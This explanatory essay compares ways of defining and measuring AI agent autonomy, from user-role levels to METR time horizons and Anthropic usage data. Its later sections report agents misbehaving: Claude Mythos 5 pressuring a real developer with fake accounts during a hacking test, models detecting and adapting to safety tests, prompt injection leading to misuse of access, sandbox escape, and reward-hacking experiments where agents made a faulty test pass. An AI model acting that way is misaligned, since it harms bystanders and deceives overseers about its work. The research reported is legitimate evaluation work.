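At level 1 (L1), the user is an operator who plans the research and calls on the agent for help. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports and completes lines of code while the user analyses a dataset. It can propose an action unprompted, but it acts only when the user invokes it or approves the proposal.

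At L2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the two divide the work. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it reports the problem and the user tells it to skip the article. The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any point, for instance if the agent starts inventing references.

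At L3, the user is a consultant and the agent leads. It plans the project, does most of the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences, such as which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can comment, pause the run and request changes, but may have no way to edit the work or take control. For example, a user who wants to drop a step from the plan asks the agent to rewrite it.

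At L4, the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments. It contacts the user only if it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can list in advance which actions need approval. An L3 agent might ask what the final report should contain, while an L4 agent chooses a bulleted summary and asks the user to confirm it.

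At L5, the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents usually outweigh the benefits. They see possible exceptions for agents in closed environments and for work so complex that a person's corrections would introduce errors.

Their examples from June 2025 include Microsoft Copilot at L1, Gemini Deep Research at L3, the coding agent Devin at L4 and the Minecraft agent Voyager at L5. OpenAI's Operator is at L2, where the user is a collaborator, so its name doesn't indicate its level.

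Each level combines who plans, when the agent asks the user for input and whether the user can take over. These three change together in the example, but in other agents one can change without the others.

### Autonomy as a design decision

The model, tools and environment stay the same at all five levels of the example, which supports Feng and colleagues' claim that developers can choose autonomy separately from capability. Autonomy can also stay the same while agency changes. Giving a web browser to the background agent that has only a calculator would increase its agency, but its user would still have nothing to do.

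The claim is convincing about what developers can choose, but less convincing about which choices will work. An L3 agent has to judge when to consult its user, and an L4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems. An L4 agent with a weaker model would still be an L4 agent, but it would ask for approval at the wrong moments. Capability therefore limits which roles a developer can safely leave to the user, even though it doesn't determine the role.

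### Two schemes that use the same numbers differently

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, also treat autonomy as a choice, but they connect it more closely to capability. They rank AI systems by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. Better systems "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, and full autonomy probably requires a general system that outperforms nearly all skilled adults. People can still choose a lower level than the system allows, just as a driving instructor might want a car with no automation even after fully self-driving cars become common.

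*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead adapts the levels of driving automation. Its levels, A.0 to A.5, describe how much a system can do without direction from its principal, usually the person or people it works for.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does alone | Feng and colleagues: role of the user |
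|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Nothing | No such level |
| 1 | Tool | One automated task | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Consultant |
| 4 | Expert | All tasks in certain circumstances | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | All tasks, without oversight | Observer |

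The word "consultant" refers to the AI in one scheme and the user in another. For Morris and colleagues, the consultant is an AI that does substantial work when a person calls on it, such as summarising a set of documents. This is closest to Feng and colleagues' L1, where the agent also waits for the user to invoke it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is a person who advises an agent running the project. That arrangement is closest to Morris and colleagues' level 4. A purchasing rule that allowed only "consultant-level" agents could permit either arrangement.

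The top levels also differ. Morris and colleagues expect a level 5 agent to know when to consult people, while Feng and colleagues' L5 agent gives them no way to get involved. In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed level 5 as not yet unlocked. Yet Feng and colleagues put Voyager, a 2023 agent that only plays Minecraft, at L5 because its user has no part in the work.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy separately from three other properties: impact on the environment, complexity of goals, and generality. They put both the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 for autonomy, but Claude scores higher on the other three. ChatGPT-3.5 is at A.2 and Waymo's driverless car at A.4. Separate ratings would help a regulator, since an error by a Go program does much less harm than an error by a car.

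The autonomy levels still depend partly on capability. A system that fails at most of its tasks can't be at A.3, whatever role its designers leave to the user. Replacing an agent's model with a more capable one could therefore raise its level, even if the user's role stays the same. The levels also lose some of what made the driving scale useful. SAE's level 3 requires a person to take over on request, whereas A.3 requires only user input on critical decisions, so an A.3 agent might have no fallback.

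### Assisted evaluation, step by step

Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a useful first check but say it doesn't capture how the user and agent interact. They propose assisted evaluation, in which an agent attempts benchmark tasks while a standby user, either a person or another AI agent, helps when needed. The evaluators look for the least help the agent needs to reach a success threshold, *T*.

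Suppose the evaluators give 50 projects, each with a failing test, to the coding agent with Model A and set *T* at 80%. The agent has to repair 40 of the projects.

1. **No help.** The agent works alone and repairs 31 projects, or 62%. At 80% or more, it would have been at L5.
2. **Help typical of L4.** The standby user approves or rejects actions and supplies missing passwords. The agent repairs 37, or 74%, which is still too few.
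3. **Help typical of L3.** The standby user also answers questions about how the software should behave. The agent repairs 42, or 84%, and passes.
4. **Classification.** The evaluators check the log of the user's involvement against the descriptions of the levels, and assign L3.

If the agent had failed the third round, the evaluators would have allowed L2 help and then L1 help. Running all five rounds is expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators start at the level they expect and move up or down from there.

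The result depends heavily on *T*. The same agent would be at L5 with a threshold of 60%, at L4 with 70%, and at L2 or below with 90%. If the agent's true success rate with L4 help is 74%, it would by chance repair at least 40 of 50 new projects about one time in five, and the evaluators would then assign L4. A more skilled standby user could also raise the scores without any change to the agent. Evaluators would therefore need to publish the threshold, the tasks and a description of the helper along with the level.

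### Involvement by design and involvement by need

A bigger problem is that Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much user involvement developers design into an agent, but their assisted evaluation measures the least involvement the agent needs to succeed.

Case 2, the loop with approval, is at L1 by design because a person has to approve every command, which is one of the controls that Feng and colleagues require at L1. In the assisted evaluation above, however, it is at L3, because Model A passes once the user answers its questions and doesn't need anyone to plan the work. The evaluators would have to turn the approval prompts off for the first round, since no command would run with them on, and that would turn case 2 into case 3.

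Case 3, the loop without approval, uses the same model, so it would also come out at about L3. But its designers didn't set the agent up to consult anyone. In ordinary use it would work alone, and it would fail at 38% of its jobs if they resembled the benchmark. A customer who saw "L3" on the label would expect the agent to ask questions, which it might never do. The label would also make an unreliable, unsupervised agent look less autonomous than a reliable one with the same settings.

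The model also affects the level. If Model B repaired 45 of the 50 projects without help, case 4 would be at L5. Cases 3 and 4 differ only in the model, so the procedure makes the level depend on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

At one point they instead describe the goal as measuring the involvement an agent *requests*. This would separate cases 2 and 3 much better. In a session of 40 commands, the agent in case 2 requests 40 approvals, while the agent in case 3 might request nothing. Evaluators could count these requests under the settings customers will use.

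The amount of user involvement an agent needs is still worth measuring, as long as the measurement doesn't replace the autonomy level. If an agent needs more help than its design provides, the developer should add supervision or restrict its tasks. If it needs less, the developer could consider removing some prompts to the user. But a benchmark score can't justify removing a prompt that protects against rare but serious mistakes, since an agent can pass 80% of its tasks and do great damage in one of the others.

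### The five cases by role

The table below ranks the five cases by the role their design leaves to the user.

| Case | Level by design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly pipeline | L5 | Nobody takes part once the script starts |
| 2. Loop with approval | L1 | The user approves every command |
| 3. Loop without approval | L4 or L5 | It depends on whether the agent can ask for help |
| 4. Loop with a stronger model | L4 or L5 | The user's role is the same as in case 3 |
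| 5. Orchestrator | L5 for the whole system | No person takes part in the run |

Case 1 fits L5 only if the level depends solely on the user's role. Feng and colleagues also describe an L5 agent as planning all of its tasks, but a programmer has already done most of the planning for the pipeline.

Case 2 has the opposite problem. The user approves actions as at L1, but the agent does the planning, as at L3 or L4. L4 doesn't fit, despite its name "approver", because an L4 user deals only with obstacles and consequential actions. This classification makes the user an operator, who is supposed to be in charge of the plan, even though the user approved 200 commands without ever seeing the decision to replace the date-handling library.

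In case 3, turning off the approval prompts doesn't by itself make the agent L5. The model can still stop calling tools and ask the user a question, and the user may be able to interrupt the run with new instructions. If so, L4 fits better, even though nobody approves consequential actions. The agent is at L5 if the user can only watch or stop the run. The step from L4 to L5 can therefore be small in practice, and Feng and colleagues criticise laboratories' risk thresholds partly for treating such cases as very different.

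Case 5 has several users. The orchestrator is the user of each sub-agent, because it starts the sub-agent with a request. If the orchestrator plans everything and hands over one small step at a time, the sub-agent is at L1. If it hands over the whole search for the fault and only reads the result, the sub-agent is close to L5. A sub-agent that asks the orchestrator to clarify the request does not become the orchestrator's user, because it didn't make the original request.

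The reviewing model is not a user either, for the same reason. It approves and blocks actions as a person might at L4, but its decisions don't count as user involvement under the definition.

Every sub-agent could therefore be at L1 while no human took part in the run. Levels for sub-agents might help a developer who wants to combine them, but they would mislead a customer who took "L1" to mean that a person was in charge. A label for the whole system should give the role of the person at the top.

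### Ratings of thirty products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of ratings on the five levels. It documents 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. Feng also led the work that defined the five levels. The Index includes only products that reached at least L2, so it can't show how common L1 assistants are.

| Type of product | Number | Usual levels | How people take part |
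|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | The user often sends a new message after each set of actions |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | The user has little chance to intervene during a task |
| Enterprise, during design | 13 | L1 to L2 | A person sets the triggers, actions and limits |
| Enterprise, once deployed | The same 13 | L3 to L5 | An event such as a new email can start the agent |

In five of the 30 products, users cannot easily intervene once a task has started. Six of the enterprise products can run without any human involvement in the task itself. The website of the AI Agent Index (2025) counts 13 products with "frontier levels of autonomy", only four of which disclose any safety evaluations of the agent.

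Most products cover a range of levels. Staufer and colleagues put Perplexity's Comet browser at L4 to L5 and ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. They put Claude Code at L1 to L4 because it resembles a simple chatbot in its planning mode but can take many steps without approval in its automatic mode. It still asks for clarification when necessary, which supports putting case 3 at L4. But a range of L1 to L4 covers four of the five levels, so it is of little use to a buyer. Rating each feature separately, as SAE does, would be more informative. The usual range for chat products also stops at L3, although that group includes ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, which both reach L4.

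In enterprise products, it can be unclear whose role counts. Staufer and colleagues rate HubSpot's Breeze at L1 to L3 when a business is setting up agents by filling in templates, and at L5 once a change in the customer database can trigger the agent. The employee who set up the agent was closely involved at that stage but may know nothing about a particular run. The L5 rating matters more to anyone whose records the agent changes.

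The ratings also show whether products have the controls their level requires. The only control that Feng and colleagues require at L5 is an off switch. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent in four products, including Breeze. Breeze may have an undocumented off switch, but a regulator could reasonably ask HubSpot to demonstrate it.

The researchers based the ratings on public documents, demonstrations and comments from companies. They sometimes explored a product's interface, but they ran no experiments to see when an agent asked for help. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but few sent substantive comments. At least two researchers checked every entry, and they had to resolve disagreements in 37 of 1,350 fields. Those fields cover everything from prices to release dates, so the small share of disagreements doesn't show how reliably people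 can assign a level of autonomy. Agreement is also easier when the ratings are wide ranges.

For products that let customers build their own agents, the researchers rated the most capable agent a customer could easily create. This rating is useful to a regulator who wants to know what a product allows, but it may overstate the autonomy of the agents most customers run.

Converting between schemes caused another difficulty. Staufer and colleagues treat Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to L2 in their admission rule. But at A.3 the system does most of the work and gets input on critical decisions, which sounds more like L3, where the user is a consultant. A product could therefore meet one half of the rule and not the other.

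Companies can also apply the five levels to agents they build for themselves. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to help sort such agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. The user's role is a sensible part of that assessment, but it isn't enough on its own. An unsupervised calculator agent could be at L5 and do very little harm, while an L1 agent with access to a company's payment system could do a great deal of harm if its operator approved the wrong transfer.

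## Judging autonomy by what the agent does

After a switch from Model A to Model B, an agent may start finishing jobs it used to abandon, even though the scaffold's code and the user's role have not changed. A behavioural definition, based on how the running system acts, would count this as a change in autonomy. Researchers can observe that behaviour in a test or in everyday use, and the results can be very different.

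In a test, an agent is more autonomous if it can finish harder tasks without help. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation is a variant that measures the least help an agent needs. In use, an agent is more autonomous if it does more without help. A very capable agent could still score low on this second measure if its users never let it work alone.

### Timing tasks with people

The best-known test measure is the time horizon, developed at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

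METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR pays skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

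The professionals have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which can be a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex, and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks to bring out the model's full ability. The agent attempts each task in the main set six times, working alone within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Reviewers look for runs that earned credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The result describes the model and scaffold together, though people usually quote it as a fact about the model.

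### From success rates to a horizon

Success usually falls as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of β.

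Suppose Model B, in the loop without approval (case 4), has a horizon of four hours and a β of 1.

| Time a person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of one hour. If Model A has the same β but a 50% horizon of one hour, it has a 50% chance of repairing a fault that takes a person an hour, while Model B has an 80% chance. In a real evaluation, METR instead starts with the passes and failures and finds the values of *h* and β that fit them best.

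A four-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a four-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

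### The newest estimates and their limits

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

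METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

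The same update shows a weakness in work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Long horizons are hard to measure because long tasks are scarce. The set METR introduced in January had 228 tasks. Only 31 took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and none took more than 30 hours. In March, METR (2026) examined how much the estimates depended on choices in the analysis.

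| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Fit another reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | The best models fall by perhaps 30%, but possibly by nothing or by 60% |

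In the first row, the agent does better but its horizon gets shorter. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves its 50% point toward longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and moves the point back toward shorter ones. So a horizon near the limit of the task set can depend on tasks that take a few minutes.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated.

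These problems affect the trend much less. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blogger reanalysed the data, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A forecaster can still use the trend, but a regulator who has to classify a particular agent needs the horizon itself.

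Time horizons share a problem with ordinal scales, even though they are measured in people's working time, which is a ratio scale. Equal ratios of time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks between about two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for models. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

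### How long agents run in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents.

The researchers measured each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question, or the user stopped it. This is a larger unit than the single round trip that Anthropic's developer guide calls a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months.

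The longest turns changed much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

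People let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions when they had fewer than 50 sessions of experience, and in over 40% when they had 750. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Users who interrupt an agent are watching it, but they may still miss the mistakes that matter.

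Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer users a choice between approaches.

Anthropic could not tell which requests on its public interface belonged to the same session, so it examined 998,481 tool calls individually. Claude rated each call for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications, which is fairly similar to the failing-test job, averaged 4.8 and 3.6. Anthropic uses these scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

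A person seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But a customer's staff might review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

### Who decides and who acts

Turn length measures how long an agent acts but not how much it decides. Anthropic's more recent *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure both, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

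Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about ten actions on average in response to each user message, and sometimes more than 100. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, the average was about 16.

This separates deciding from acting, which the working definition of autonomy combined. By this measure, the typical agent has a lot of autonomy in carrying out work and much less in choosing it. But the result depends on how well a model can recognise decisions in a transcript, and a choice the agent never mentioned would be easy to miss.

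The agent also took more actions per message for experts (about 12) than for novices (about five), so the same product would seem more than twice as autonomous with an expert as with a novice.

The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it would exclude anything like the nightly pipeline. It also measures each session separately, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers often run several agent sessions at once. Someone supervising five agents can give each only part of their attention, and neither turn length nor the number of actions would reflect this.

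### Why a working week becomes 45 seconds

Much of the very large gap between the test results and the usage data comes from measuring different things. METR reports how long a person would take, while Anthropic reports how long the agent ran. Suppose a job would take a person five hours and the agent works five times as fast. If the agent stops twice, at equal intervals, to ask questions, the job counts as five hours in METR's test and as three 20-minute turns in Anthropic's data.

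The tasks also differ, because METR chooses difficult ones to find out where an agent starts to fail, while users ask for whatever they need, which is often a small change. A failed run lowers the horizon in METR's test, but a turn in Anthropic's data counts in full even if the agent spends 45 minutes making no progress. A better model might also finish the same work sooner, which would shorten its turns and make the agent seem less autonomous.

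Anthropic nevertheless concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes, while warning that the two are not directly comparable. The comparison adds little support for an overhang, because an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and few users would call that handling the job. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only a little over one hour.

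Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these employees know the product unusually well.

### Rare actions

An average can hide a rare but very harmful action. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing AI agents' hacking abilities when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents acted against real targets in only a small number of runs.

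A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. If an agent did something harmful once in every 1,000 runs on average, an evaluation of that size would miss it about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). Evaluators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Similarly, METR does not report a horizon at 99% success because measuring it would require many more tasks.

Usage data include far more runs, but to protect privacy, Anthropic groups similar actions and leaves out groups that involve too few customers or tool calls. This could remove the unusual behaviour a regulator wants to know about. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls in the sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible.

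### The choice of tasks

The result of any behavioural measure depends on which tasks it includes. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The method does not work at all in some areas. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes cases where the time people needed to complete a task was too weakly related to the agent's success.

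Even within software and AI research, results vary widely. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports data from OpenAI's own research work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If longer tasks are harder, this implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

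In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% success. Naam estimated METR horizons for the models that OpenAI and Google use internally. These were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons in the companies' own work. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

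The tasks in usage data also change over time. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A change in the average length of a turn could therefore come from a change in the tasks, the users or the agent.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's everyday behaviour if the model detects the test and behaves differently. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

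A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it, so its suspicion does not by itself make the test result wrong. But evaluators can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was the reason.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count harmful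 behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The problem is probably less serious for time horizons than for tests of restraint. A model that suspects a test can still try to repair the fault, and its measured horizon would be too short only if it deliberately did badly. But if evaluators measure how often the case 3 agent asks before it merges, a model that suspects a test might ask every time, then merge without asking when customers are using it.

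Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by removing inconsistencies in the data that show the model it is being tested. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, as long as the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model does. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

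### The five cases in tests and in use

The table uses the invented horizons of one hour for Model A and four hours for Model B, both in a loop without approval.

| Case | Timed test | Usage data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly pipeline | The horizon of the whole pipeline, which could be shorter or longer than one hour | No human involvement, if the data include non-interactive runs |
| 2. Loop with approval | One hour, if the evaluators approve every command | An approval for every command |
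| 3. Loop without approval | One hour | No approvals, and often one turn for the whole job |
| 4. Loop with a stronger model | Four hours | No approvals, with shorter or longer turns than in case 3 |
| 5. Orchestrator | The horizon of the whole system, including the effect of blocked actions | No human involvement |

The timed test clearly separates case 4 from case 3, but it can't separate case 3 from case 2. The evaluators approve every command, which removes the only difference between those two cases. If they refused bad commands instead, case 2 might get a longer horizon, but the evaluators would deserve part of the credit.

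The number of approvals in usage data clearly separates cases 2 and 3. Turn length is less reliable. A turn in case 2 lasts a few seconds if a permission prompt counts as a stop, but otherwise a turn in which the user approves 40 commands could look like a long stretch of independent work.

In case 4, turns could become shorter or longer. Model B might repair the same faults faster, or its users might start giving it larger jobs. A company that tracked only turn length could record a drop in its agent's autonomy after an upgrade that let it do far more alone.

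The pipeline's fixed steps might help with routine faults but prevent the model from investigating unusual ones, so Model A's horizon in a free loop is a poor guide to case 1. Case 5 is similarly complicated because its sub-agents might solve harder problems together, but the reviewing model might block some commands that the repair needs. If the sub-agents work in parallel, the run would also be shorter than their combined working time.

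Counting decisions can show who made them, which horizons and turns do not. The user in case 2 approved 200 commands, so turn data would show close supervision. But a classifier that detected the choice to replace the date-handling library would attribute that planning decision to the agent.

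## Where the three definitions disagree

The table ranks the five test cases under each definition, using the invented horizons of one hour for Model A and four hours for Model B.

| Case | Structural | Role-based | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly pipeline | Low for control flow, high for running without a person | L5 | Horizon unknown; nobody involved in use |
| 2. Loop with approval | High for control flow, low for running without a person | L1 | One hour in a test; an approval for every command in use |
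| 3. Loop without approval | High on both | L4 or L5 | One hour in a test; no approvals in use |
| 4. Loop with a stronger model | High on both | L4 or L5 | Four hours in a test; no approvals in use |
| 5. Orchestrator | High on both | L5 | Horizon unknown; nobody involved in use |

The definitions disagree on cases 1, 2 and 4. The nightly pipeline ranks highest by role, because nobody takes part in its runs, but lowest on LangChain's ladder, because a script determines every step. The loop with approval ranks lowest by role, but in a timed test it has the same horizon as the loop without approval. The stronger model in case 4 quadruples the horizon but doesn't change the scaffold or the user's role.

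These conflicts arise because the definitions depend on different facts, so better measurement would not remove the conflicts. Choosing between the definitions requires an argument about which facts matter.

### The structural argument

The argument for a structural definition has three premises. First, rules for agents need a property that someone can check before release. Second, inspectors can check code and settings before release. Third, code and settings limit what the system can do, whichever model it runs. If all three are true, an inspector can determine an upper limit on an agent's autonomy without running the agent.

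An agent clearly needs to be checked before release when nobody can undo the harm, but the check doesn't have to consist of reading code. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose are based on a third party's tests and on an "autonomy case", the developer's evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. So the need for a check before release supports any definition that allows testing in advance.

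Inspectors can check the settings a product ships with, but customers change them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have used the mode that skips approval or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips approval. An inspector who rated Claude Code as a loop with approval would have been wrong about those sessions. Rating the most permissive setting would avoid this mistake, but it would give many coding agents the same high rank.

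The premise that settings limit what a system can do is weakest for agents that run arbitrary code. A Claude Code user can allow every command that starts with "python" and keep the approval prompts for all others. Python will then run whatever code the model writes, including code that deletes files, without asking the user. Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing any command. About half of the active users of the terminal version have written a rule that allows some shell commands, and many of these rules are for programs like Python. When the reviewing model is on, Claude Code ignores the rules for such programs because they would let commands skip the review.

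The premise is much stronger for the agent's environment, which Cihon and colleagues rate separately, because a sandbox can block network access whatever code the model writes. In the failing-test job, though, the agent's credentials let it merge code that later runs on the company's servers, outside the sandbox. The upper limit on the harm is then roughly whatever the company's software can do, which is correct but not very informative about the agent.

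Case 4 tests the premise differently, because the same limit may not hold equally well against both models. A sandbox is software and can have faults, so a model that is better at finding faults might escape from a sandbox that held its predecessor, and the agent's structural rank would not change. If the limit does hold equally well against both models, a defender of code inspection could say that Model B merely comes closer to it, which is a good answer for someone planning for the worst case.

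### The behavioural argument

A behavioural definition instead assumes that harm and benefit come from what a system does, that systems with the same parts can act differently, and that evaluators can sample behaviour well enough to rely on the results.

Permissions that an agent has never used still matter, even though harm comes from actions. An agent might have access to a company's payroll for a year without touching it, but a single web page containing an attacker's instructions could lead it to misuse that access.

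*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides strong evidence that the same agent can act differently. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or treating test inputs as special cases, and required an agent that could not finish the task as specified to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

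When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests or "rejected" if it failed. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The team instructions also said that the record would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got this sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Another experiment isolated the teammates' influence better by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record.

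| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

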